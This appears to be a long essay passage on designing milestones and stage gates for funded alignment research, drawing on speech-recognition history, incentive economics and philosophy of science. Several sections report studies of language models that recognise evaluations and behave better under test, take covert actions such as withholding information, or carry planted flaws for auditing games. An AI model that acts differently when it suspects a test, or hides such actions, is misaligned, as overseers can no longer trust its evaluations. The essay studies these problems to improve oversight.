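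*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma wrongly described the range of outputs of a short function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the agent's predictions, though all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

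The comparison is not quite a fair test of the tools, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown flaw. Karvonen and colleagues offer a further plausible explanation. A planted flaw often appears inside the model as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so it stands out, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt and so looks unremarkable. If they are right, a team could meet every milestone in an auditing game with a tool of little use on ordinary models.

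Researchers can try to make planted flaws more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes criteria for realism and finds that they correlate with how easy the models are to audit. It also warns that the criteria are proxies, which may stop working once people optimise for them.

Evidence about much stronger models is necessarily indirect. PGR is meant to provide some, with a small teacher model standing in for a human and a large student model for a system beyond human ability. However, a small model's errors may differ from a person's, and the student in the experiment had no incentive to mislead its teacher. Chen and colleagues tested whether their methods worked on larger models, but the two models compared were both small, and the 4.7-fold difference in their size is slight compared with the gap between them and much stronger models.

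Bowkis and colleagues point out that many favourable scores do not necessarily add up to strong evidence. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if all three fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, they will all miss it in 20% of cases, and the second and third tests add nothing. Researchers often do not know whether their tests' errors are independent.

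A field can make progress by checking predictions from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues propose training a system to forecast a new model's failures from information about earlier models, and testing it on past generations. A funder could likewise check whether last year's scores on any measure predicted how this year's models behaved. A good record would justify more trust in the measure's predictions for the next generation, but not for a much larger change between generations.

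### How speech recognition gained its measures

Other fields have had to build their measures. In the 1960s, the engineer John Pierce contributed to a sceptical report on machine translation and later accused speech researchers of relying on glamour and deceit. Funding for speech and language research in the United States then became scarce. According to Kenneth Church's *Emerging trends* (2017), the programme manager Charles Wayne restarted the funding in the mid-1980s with an emphasis on evaluation, which would protect the research against Pierce's charge.

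Under this approach, every team worked on the same task with the same data. According to *Evaluation of Text and Speech Systems* (2007), DARPA paid for the evaluations, the Linguistic Data Consortium distributed recordings and transcripts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed and ran the tests. The organization scoring the systems therefore had none of its own in the competition. The first of DARPA's benchmark tests of speech recognition was in March 1987, and four more followed by October 1989, about eight months apart.

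In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho calls this the common task framework, a term he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Its ingredients are public training data, competitors with the same prediction task, and a referee who automatically scores entries on test data the competitors cannot see. Donoho gives the framework much of the credit for the later success of machine learning.

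The usual score for speech recognition was the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's output with a correct transcript, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "the team missed its first milestone" and the system writes "the team missed first mile stone". The system has deleted "its", replaced "milestone" with "mile" and inserted "stone". That is three errors in six words, so the word error rate is 50%.

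A listener might count only two mistakes, because the system heard "milestone" correctly and merely split it. *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, by Fisher and Fiscus of NIST, presents better ways to match the words in the two texts, including a technique for identifying splits and merges. Even a score that looks obvious in hindsight required continuing research by people whose job was to measure.

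The score did not predict performance outside the tests very well either. Error rates in actual use were typically two to four times as high as in an evaluation. Speech research advanced anyway, partly because the tests became harder over time. A measure can thus be useful for comparing methods long before it is accurate enough to certify a product, and stage gates mostly depend on such comparisons. Much faster computers also contributed to the progress, since researchers could finish in a day experiments that had once been impractical.

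### Where alignment has a known right answer

In speech research, people could cheaply transcribe many hours of recordings and mostly agree on what had been said. A lower error rate also meant better transcription, which was close to what DARPA wanted. Without these conditions, shared data and an independent scorer would have helped little. DARPA had also funded speech research toward a target from 1971 to 1976, but that had not been enough to create a lasting system of measurement.

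Several alignment problems have something that can play the role of the transcript, as the following table shows.

| Problem | Source of the right answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a weaker supervisor | Correct answers that the student never sees | Human errors, which may differ from a small model's |
| Finding a hidden flaw | The team that planted it | Flaws that arise naturally |
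| Explaining a model's behaviour | Running the model again with an edited prompt | Causes that no edit to the prompt can reveal |
| Reducing a known failure | Labels or scoring rules in a benchmark | Failures without a benchmark |
| Proving a stated property | A proof checker | Whether the property amounts to safety |
| Predicting whether a far more capable model would resist control | None at present | |

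Explaining behaviour may be the closest match to speech recognition. Researchers do not have to plant anything, and they can establish the right answer by changing the prompt and counting the results. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation costs one to two dollars, so a funder could afford many thousands. They acknowledge that anyone who can run the model could get the answer without the tool being tested. The hope is that a tool that does well on these cases will also be more trustworthy where nobody can check its answers, such as when researchers want to know whether a model recognised a test without saying so. A funder could use the score to compare tools now and treat that hope as a separate hypothesis.

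Alignment also has a difficulty that speech research never had, because a model, unlike a recording, may behave differently if it recognises a test. Test material also goes out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to adapt their benchmarks to each model as the tasks become easier for more capable ones. A shared alignment task would therefore need regular maintenance, and scores from different years might not be comparable.

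Independent scoring is probably easier to arrange than a good answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench models, the auditing agent and the scoring procedure themselves, although they released them for others to use. Taylor and colleagues had a referee who enforced the rules and judged the auditors' evidence. NIST could again act as the scorer, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is already a partner in AI Forge. DARPA lists better evaluations among the programme's research challenges, including common metrics for how well AI systems withstand deliberate attack. A team could therefore deliver a measure, and a funder could judge it at a gate by whether its scores predict results on models and tasks the team has not seen.

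## How milestones become gameable or arbitrary

When a team's funding depends on a score, the team has a reason to work on whatever raises the score. Economists have studied this effect in schools, factories and sales forces, and their models help show when a gate does more harm than good.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone when only some of their tasks can be measured. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested in standardised exams.

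In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also draws effort away from the other task. The best rate for the bonus is a fraction with this numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. If measured work is worth 1, unmeasured work is worth 3, and one displaces the other almost completely, the numerator is close to −2 and the employer does better with no bonus.

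Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the unmeasured task is so important that the job is worthless without it, a fixed wage is best even for a worker who does not mind risk. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely include penalties for delay in contracts with builders, though delays are common and disruptive. A builder facing such a penalty could finish on time by doing careless work. Commercial buyers do use these penalties, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because such buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

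The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, because they enjoy it up to a point, and that the two tasks compete for time. The first assumption is plausible for alignment researchers, many of whom chose the field for its mission. If the second is wrong and the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus becomes stronger. For example, a researcher writing the code for an experiment on debate may discover that the theory behind it was vague, so a milestone for the code would also advance the theory.

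A stage gate also differs from the bonus in the model, which rises steadily with output, because it rewards only reaching a threshold. A team slightly short of the threshold has a strong incentive to drop all other work until the review, while one that has safely passed it gains nothing by going further and can return to unmeasured work.

### A team with ten months

Suppose a team has ten months. A month of measured work, such as improving a benchmark score, is worth 1 to the funder, and a month of unmeasured work, such as finding out whether the benchmark means anything, is worth 3. The funder sets a milestone that takes eight months of measured work to reach. The team reaches it and spends the other two months on unmeasured work, so the funder gets 8 + (2 × 3) = 14.

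Without the gate, a diligent team would spend all ten months on the unmeasured work and produce 30, more than twice the 14 it produces with the gate. But a team without the gate that wasted six months would produce only 4 × 3 = 12. The gate therefore helps if the team would otherwise waste more than about five and a third months.

Usually the funder does not know which kind of team it is funding. If these are the only two possibilities, the gate gives higher expected output only when the chance that the team is diligent is below one in nine. At exactly one in nine, the free team's expected output is (30 × 1/9) + (12 × 8/9) = 14, the same as with the gate.

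Even this calculation favors the gate, because it assumes that a team that would waste six months if left alone will work hard in the two months left after the milestone. If it wastes those as well, the funder gets 8, less than the free team's 12. The result also depends on how demanding the milestone is. One that takes three months leaves seven for unmeasured work, so a diligent team produces 3 + 21 = 24. That is 6 less than a diligent free team would produce, but more than a free team would produce if it wasted more than two months.

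The values 1 and 3 are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones well in a preparadigmatic field. If a benchmark tracks safety, a measured month may be as valuable as an unmeasured one, in which case the gate does no harm. The argument against gates is strongest when people doubt the measure but trust the researchers' ability and motivation.

### Harpy and the speech target of 1971

A team can also reach a milestone exactly as written without giving the funder what it wanted. ARPA's first large speech programme (1971 to 1976) is an example. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) reports that Lawrence Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year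 for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow.

The advisers turned this into specific performance goals. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, the system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, keep semantic errors below 10% and stay within a set amount of computing. A semantic error is a mistake about what the speaker meant, so a system could mishear a minor word without making one.

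Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a system called Harpy in September 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, understood both men and women, made semantic errors 5% of the time and ran about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

Harpy did well partly because its designers had limited what people could say to it. They compiled every sentence its grammar allowed, with the possible pronunciations, into a single network of about 15,000 points, and the program searched for the path that best matched the sound. At a typical point in a sentence, only about 33 of the 1,011 words in its vocabulary could come next. The targets allowed an artificial grammar and did not require one that people would find natural to use.

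The grammar made a large difference. Reddy reports that another Carnegie Mellon system, Hearsay-II, made semantic errors 16% of the time with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one. A system built by Bolt, Beranek and Newman used a grammar that allowed an average of 196 possible next words, and it misunderstood more than half of its test sentences. Its task and speakers also differed from Harpy's, so the comparison is loose, but a target that didn't specify the grammar was clearly much easier for some teams than for others.

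ARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and they later disagreed about the outcome. The National Research Council writes that Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, yet some researchers and ARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. ARPA ended it without funding the second five years. J. C. R. Licklider, one of the advisers who had recommended the targets, later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device. He thought it had been too early to push for a working system.

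The targets permitted what Harpy's designers did, so it would be unfair to call it cheating. The programme also produced useful work. Dragon, another of its Carnegie Mellon systems, treated speech as a statistical problem, and the leading dictation software of the late 1990s descended from it. But Roberts had wanted a machine that people could talk to, and the targets for vocabulary size and errors did not measure that. An alignment milestone can have the same problem. For example, a team that promises to detect 90% of deceptive answers could choose a narrow set of questions on which deception is easy to recognise.

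### Sparse autoencoders

People could see at once that Harpy was less useful than its score suggested. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, took longer to find out that their scores had been a poor guide.

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network trained to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for something a person could recognise, such as a city or an intention to deceive.

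Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers scored autoencoders on two proxies, which were how accurately the features could rebuild the original numbers and how few features were active at a time. Successive designs improved the trade-off between the two. A funder in 2024 could easily have written a milestone that required, for example, 20% less reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

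In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, comparing detectors built on autoencoder features with a linear probe. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and is a much older method that needs much less compute. The probe was nearly perfect even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on, where the autoencoder detectors did noticeably worse. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority.

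*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and also found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. One design scored slightly worse on the proxies but was much better at separating concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on artificial data whose true features were known, autoencoders explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features.

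The method may still be useful despite these findings. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders work poorly for acting on known concepts but well for discovering unknown ones. Google DeepMind tested the first use. Here too, the value of the score depends on what the funder wants from the research.

Most of the researchers who improved the proxies probably believed that better reconstruction would lead to better tools, and they were not gaming anything. A programme manager would find this kind of failure hard to prevent because there is no bad behaviour to look for. Google DeepMind's team found the problem by comparing its method with the simplest alternative on a task that mattered. The comparison was in effect a stage gate that the team set for itself, and a funder could have asked for it years earlier at little cost.

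### Milestones reached by general progress

A team can also reach its milestone because AI in general has improved. Suppose a funder funds work on a method that makes models more truthful, and the milestone is to raise the score on a truthfulness test from 50% to 65% in two years. By then, the newest model scores 66% with the team's method, so the team passes. But if the same model scores 64% without the method, the method added only two percentage points.

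*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined how common this problem was. The researchers gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score, based on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmark ranked the models in the same order as their capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

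Not every benchmark behaved this way. Scores on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models scored as less safe because they had more of this knowledge.

A high correlation makes a benchmark score weak evidence of what a grant achieved, though it does not make the benchmark invalid. A more truthful model is better for its users whatever made it truthful, so a funder who wants safer models may be satisfied with a higher score. But a programme manager deciding which of ten teams to keep needs to know what each team added.

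The correlations come from 2024 models and describe particular tests more than safety in general. Some of the same researchers later separated accuracy from honesty, which older tests had mixed together. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A milestone based on this kind of test would be harder to reach by waiting for the next model.

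The funder can solve this problem fairly cheaply with a baseline, by running the newest model with and without the team's method and paying for the difference. ARIA has asked teams in Safeguarded AI for baselines. Baselines can also protect a good team when general progress makes a target harder to reach. If new models give dangerous answers 75% of the time without a team's method and 65% with it, the team has achieved something even though it missed a target of 60%.

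A baseline does not capture every effect of general progress, however, because that progress also gives researchers better assistants. When Wen and colleagues' Claude agents outperformed people, the gain came from the agents doing the research, since the models being trained had not improved. To know what its money added, a funder would have to ask what anyone with access to the same agents could have done in a week.

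### Models that recognise the test

As Claude Sonnet 4.5's results showed, a model can also do well because it recognises the test. Models were already good at this in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so researchers also have to establish whether recognition changes its behaviour.

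In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After the training, however, the model more often noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore be absent when the model does not think it is in a test.

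Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers measure a misbehaviour rate of 10%. A team then develops a training method that doesn't change how the model behaves in real use but raises the share of tests it recognises to 90%. The measured rate falls to 2%, so the team honestly reports an 80% reduction and meets its milestone.

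A funder that rewards low rates of misbehaviour in tests will favour methods that teach models to recognise tests as well as methods that make them behave. The team may not know which kind it has developed. For alignment, this is the most serious problem in this section, because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests, so scores could become less reliable as the stakes rise.

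### Dates and thresholds without a theory

A milestone can also be set honestly and be hard to game, yet still be arbitrary. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The main step in the plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

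OpenAI based the period on when people might need a solution, because it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It could not have estimated how long the research would take, because nobody knew what the solution would look like. OpenAI also did not name a score that would count as success. It said the team would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

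The team was never tested against its deadline, because OpenAI dissolved it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. The remaining members moved to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share. In its ten months, the team produced the experiment in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Wen and colleagues later set AI agents to work on the same problem. Those agents are a narrow version of the automated researcher that OpenAI had planned, though the work used another company's models.

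This history is weak evidence about whether four years was too short, since the team lost its leaders and never had the promised resources. A funder can use a deadline based on need to decide how urgently to act and how many approaches to pay for at once. But the deadline doesn't help a programme manager judge in the second year whether the team is behind, because no one knows where it should be by then.

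Thresholds have the same weakness. ARPA-E could derive its target of $100 per kilowatt-hour from what would make grid storage useful. In alignment, no theory establishes how much of the performance gap a method must recover before people can safely supervise a system more capable than themselves, or what share of planted flaws an auditor must find, so a funder who sets either threshold at 50% is choosing it arbitrarily.

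A sharp threshold also makes chance more important. Suppose a team must find the hidden flaw in at least half of 20 models. A tool that finds 55% of flaws in the long run will fail this test about one time in four, while one that finds 45% will pass about two times in five. If the funder has no reason to prefer a 50% threshold to a 45% one, it will sometimes stop the better project over a meaningless difference in results.

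Intermediate thresholds are especially hard to choose, as the speech programme shows. Reddy's group began with Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, which got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon followed in 1974 and got 51% wrong, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy then combined the best features of the two. A 1974 gate requiring each system to beat the last in both accuracy and speed would have failed Dragon and removed one of the sources of Harpy's success. Reddy credits the group's progress largely to building intermediate systems that it meant to throw away and for which it deliberately ignored some requirements.

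The same programme is also evidence that arbitrary targets can be useful. The advisers had no theoretical basis for choosing a 10% error rate or a five-year period, and researchers had almost no experience with connected speech at the time. The targets still gave several groups a common aim, and one group reached it. Such targets become a problem when a funder treats a narrow miss as proof that the research has failed.

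### Remedies and their limits

Keeping one test hidden until the gate helps against narrow optimisation, but the test becomes less useful with repeated use. The team learns something about the questions from each result, and a team that submits twenty versions and reports the best will gain a few points by luck. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if the researchers have never seen the test. DARPA wants evaluators in AI Forge to introduce controlled changes and sudden disruptions while a test is running, and to keep changing the tests so that they stay ahead of the models. These are still research goals, and a capable model may recognise even a realistic disruption as part of a test.

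Independent testers reduce the temptation to choose favourable conditions. The National Research Council reports that after the dispute over Harpy, DARPA and its funded teams agreed on detailed criteria for the evaluations that NIST helped to run. ARIA's plans for Safeguarded AI include a red team, a group that tries to break other people's work. But a measure can be invalid even when an independent tester uses it. An outside laboratory could have measured the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders perfectly without learning whether they were useful.

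Shared evaluations may also make researchers' approaches too similar. The National Research Council notes that the annual speech recognition tests led every participant to adopt the most successful techniques quickly, but may have narrowed the range of approaches. This risk is greater in a preparadigmatic field. Dragon's statistical method was far from the mainstream when its designers began, and nobody yet knows which of the present approaches to alignment might succeed in the same way.

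Several measures are safer than one if they do not all share a flaw, but they take up more of a team's time. In the earlier example, a second benchmark that takes two months would leave no time for unmeasured work. If those two months were also worth only 1 each, the funder's total would fall from 14 to 10.

The ARPA model normally lets programme managers revise milestones during a project, and they naturally do so when an AI model starts to recognise a test or a proxy turns out to be poor. DARPA plans to update its list of research challenges for AI Forge every six months for a similar reason. Revision carries the danger that Adner and Levinthal describe, because a team about to fail can always argue that the measure was wrong. A manager can limit this by asking for changes before the results are known, writing down the reason, and applying the new test to every team it affects. But some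 good arguments for a change will appear only after a failure, and the manager then has to judge whether the measure or the team is at fault.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another solution, which is to divide the tasks between workers. In their model, the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A funder could set firm milestones for a team that builds tests and software, and give a second team a fixed grant to work out what the tests mean. The second team would have no reason to neglect its work to raise a score. This only works if the tasks can be separated, and in alignment research they often cannot. The people who best understand why a benchmark is misleading are often those who have spent months trying to improve their results on it.

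## How to decide whether to continue without an agreed metric

A programme manager who distrusts every available score still has to decide at each stage gate whether to pay for more research. Like a medical test, the gate will sometimes be wrong, failing good research or passing bad research. A funder who knows roughly how often each error happens can work out whether the gate is worth having.

### The gate as a noisy test

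Suppose that a research agenda has a 10% chance of success, that success would be worth 100, and that the next stage costs 5. Call the agenda good if it would succeed with the money and bad if it would not. Nobody can see which it is. A funder who pays for the next stage regardless can expect to gain:

(0.10 × 100) − 5 = 5

Now suppose that a free review passes 90% of good agendas and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 agendas, 10 are good and nine of those pass. Of the 90 bad ones, nine also pass. The funder pays for 18 stages and gets nine successes, so the expected gain per agenda is:

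(0.09 × 100) − (0.18 × 5) = 9 − 0.9 = 8.1

A weaker review might pass 60% of good agendas and 40% of bad ones. Six good agendas and 36 bad ones then get through, and a funder who obeys the result mechanically can expect:

(0.06 × 100) − (0.42 × 5) = 6 − 2.1 = 3.9

This is worse than having no gate. Across the 100 agendas, the funder saves 290 by not funding 58 stages, but loses four successes worth 400.

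A rational funder would keep funding an agenda that fails the weak gate. Four of the 58 agendas that fail it are good, so a failed agenda has a 4/58, or 6.9%, chance of success, and paying for its next stage is worth 6.9 − 5 = 1.9. The funder would also continue after a pass, so the review changes nothing and the expected gain is 5 again. At the strong gate, only one of the 82 agendas that fail is good. The funder should stop after a failure there, because the 1.2% chance of success is well below the 5% at which the stage pays for itself.

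Failing a review lowers this agenda's chance of success below 5% only if bad agendas fail at least 2.1 times as often as good ones. They fail nine times as often at the strong gate, but only 1.5 times as often at the weak gate. Repeating a weak review helps little. Failing two independent weak reviews lowers the agenda's chance of success to 4.7%, but stopping only in that case raises the expected gain from 5 to just 5.1.

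A weak gate becomes more useful when money is short. Suppose the funder can pay for only one stage, and a second agenda, also with a 10% chance, is ready to start at the same cost. The agenda that failed the gate is now worth 1.9 and the new one 5, so the funder should switch. A manager choosing four teams out of ten can thus act on evidence that would be too weak to justify stopping a team if the money had no better use.

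The error rates in this example are invented, and a funder of alignment research would struggle to estimate real ones. A manager may eventually learn how the continued projects turned out, but rarely finds out what the stopped ones would have achieved.

### Kill criteria

When the team and the manager write a kill criterion, a finding that would end the project, before a stage begins, neither has a disappointing result to defend. At the gate, the manager only has to check whether that finding has occurred. For a team working on debate between AI models, the criterion could be that, on three sets of questions, judges who read a debate are no more accurate than judges who read a single adviser's argument.

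A kill criterion can miss most bad agendas and still be valuable if it rarely stops a good one. Suppose the finding that triggers it turns up in 30% of bad agendas and 2% of good ones. With the earlier numbers, the funder stops about 27 agendas in 100 and loses 0.2 successes, which raises the expected gain from 5 to about 6.2. The weak gate catches twice as many bad agendas but does harm because it also stops 40% of the good ones.

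The manager can test a proposed criterion by asking the team how likely the result would be if its approach were sound. If the debate team says current models argue too badly for debate to help yet, the proposed result would be weak evidence about the method. The team should then name a result that would count against the method, or wait for better models.

Kill criteria fail most often because the finding that would end the project never appears. A mediocre project tends to produce mildly encouraging results for years instead. If the finding does appear, the team can dispute whether it is real, for example by blaming the judges' lack of training. Adner and Levinthal describe this difficulty of proving failure. Naming the finding in advance reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

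### Checkpoints that test assumptions

Milestones are usually used to check whether a team has reached a target. In *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995), the management scholars Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan proposed using checkpoints to test a plan's assumptions instead. They wrote for companies entering businesses they knew little about. The company starts with the profit that would make the venture worthwhile and works backwards to the sales and costs this requires. It lists every assumption along the way and schedules checkpoints to test each one before spending the money that depends on it. One person is responsible for keeping the list up to date.

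One of their examples is Disney's park near Paris. Disney expected European visitors to eat at all hours, as Americans did at its other parks, but many wanted to sit down to lunch at the same time, and the restaurants could not serve them all at once. Disney could have tested that assumption cheaply before it built the restaurants.

An alignment agenda also rests on assumptions. Debate might need four: that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, that human judges can follow the argument, that training models to win does not teach them to mislead, and that all this still holds for much more capable models. If each has a 56% chance of being true, independently of the others, the agenda has about a 10% chance of success. Suppose an experiment costing 0.5 can settle one assumption. There is a 44% chance that it proves false, which saves the funder the 5 that the next stage would have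 cost. With an expected payoff of 10 before costs, the expected gain is 10 − (0.56 × 5) − 0.5 = 6.7 with the experiment, compared with 5 without it.

At the checkpoint, the manager and the team decide together whether the plan still works given what they have learned. A team that discovers it was wrong can still pass if it has a credible way around the problem, so this kind of gate suits exploratory research better than a performance target does.

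The method works less well when nobody can test the most important assumption. If the debate team confirms its first three assumptions, the chance of success rises to 56% and stays there, because no experiment on current models can settle the fourth. The method also works backwards from a goal. A company knows that it wants a profit, but alignment researchers who disagree about the goal will list different assumptions. An agenda may also fail because of an assumption that nobody thought to list.

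### Panels and forecasts

A manager can also ask a panel of outside experts whether to continue. The panel's recommendation tends to combine a judgement of how likely the agenda is to succeed with a judgement of how much success would matter. Experts who mean different things by "alignment" may agree on the first but disagree on the second. To separate the two, the manager can ask each expert for the probability of a specific result, then decide what that result would be worth.

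The manager then has to combine the forecasts. Suppose that nine of ten panellists give an agenda a 2% chance and the tenth gives it 40%. The average is 5.8%, just above the 5% needed to justify the next stage, but the median is 2%. The tenth panellist may be an enthusiast, or may be the only one who understands the approach. Neither the average nor the median is right in every case, so the manager should choose between them before seeing the forecasts, then ask the outlier for reasons.

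The funder will also find it hard to tell how well the panel forecasts rare successes. If twenty agendas each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all fail is about 12%. If each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all fail is about 36%. Twenty failures in a row would therefore be only modest evidence that a panel predicting 10% had been too optimistic, and the funder would have waited years for it.

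Forecasts are easier to check when the answer comes sooner. A funder could ask forecasters whether another laboratory will reproduce the team's main result within six months, or whether the method will still beat the simplest alternative on the next model. The forecasters would soon have a track record on such questions, though it would be weaker evidence of how well they judge the agenda as a whole.

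### Uptake by other researchers

At the gate, a manager can check whether researchers outside the team have used its definitions, tools or data in their own work, instead of asking experts for opinions. ARIA adopted a criterion like this in Safeguarded AI. Trying somebody else's method can take weeks, so a researcher who tries it and keeps using it provides better evidence than one who praises it on a panel. The criterion even suits agent foundations, where a definition has no score but may make a proof possible for other theorists.

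The manager still has to decide whose use counts. Collaborators and other teams on the same programme may adopt a tool because the funder expects it. Researchers may also adopt a method because it is fashionable, as happened with sparse autoencoders, which attracted a lot of work before comparisons with simpler methods gave disappointing results. Where rival schools rarely build on each other's results, an agenda may be popular in one school and unknown in the others.

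Uptake is also slow. At an 18-month gate, few outsiders will have had time to read a team's paper and build something on it, so a lack of users is much weaker evidence about a project than the presence of several would be.

### Lakatos on progressive and degenerating research

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way of judging research that does not need a common measure. He judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme (unrelated to an ARPA programme). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the theories in a series share a "hard core" of central claims that researchers refuse to give up. Around this core is a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its calculated orbit, for example, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and looks for another body that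 could be pulling on the planet.

Lakatos thought this stubbornness was legitimate as long as the changes kept the research programme progressive. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predicted, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would return, and the comet returned as predicted. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrially developed society. When it occurred in Russia instead, Marxists offered an explanation that Lakatos thought served only to protect the theory.

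A manager could put Lakatos's question to an alignment team. Suppose a detector of deception fails on a new model, and the team explains that the detector works only when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the team stops there, it has only excused the failure. But the explanation also implies that the detector should work if the same model has to write out its reasoning first, and should fail on other models that don't. If the team predicts both results and is right, it has learned something from the failure. Reviewers from different schools could agree that the predictions came true even if they disagreed about how much the detector mattered.

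Lakatos's test is less useful in agent foundations, where a new definition may not predict anything observable. A team can also make several successful predictions about a model without making any model safer. The test assesses whether an agenda is producing knowledge, so the funder has to decide separately whether it wants that knowledge.

### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating research programme can recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that this concession deprives the test of any force. An apparent decline may be the start of a much longer period of advance, so the test can give a scientist a reason to stop only if it comes with a time limit. Without one, he thought, Lakatos's standards were only a "verbal ornament". But any time limit raises the question "if you are permitted to wait,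 why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had objected to philosophers who would reject a theory at its first failure, because it deserved time to develop. Feyerabend pointed out that the same objection applies when the time limit expires.

Replying in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Lakatos agreed that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating research programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they admit its poor record and the risk. He intended his standards for assessing research, not for advising individual scientists on what to work on. But he added that journals should refuse to publish papers from such a programme and research foundations should refuse to fund it.

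This reply is more useful to a funder than to a philosopher. A funder at a gate only has to establish that its money would do more good elsewhere, not that the agenda is hopeless. Its budget and the other agendas waiting for support can limit how long it waits, whereas someone judging whether a theory is true has no such limit.

Feyerabend's objection still has some force, because Lakatos doesn't tell foundations when to withdraw. If they all withdrew at the same time, an agenda that could have recovered would have no chance to. This is a reason for funders to set different limits from one another, and to check whether anyone else would fund an agenda if they stopped.

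### Contracts when only the researcher sees progress

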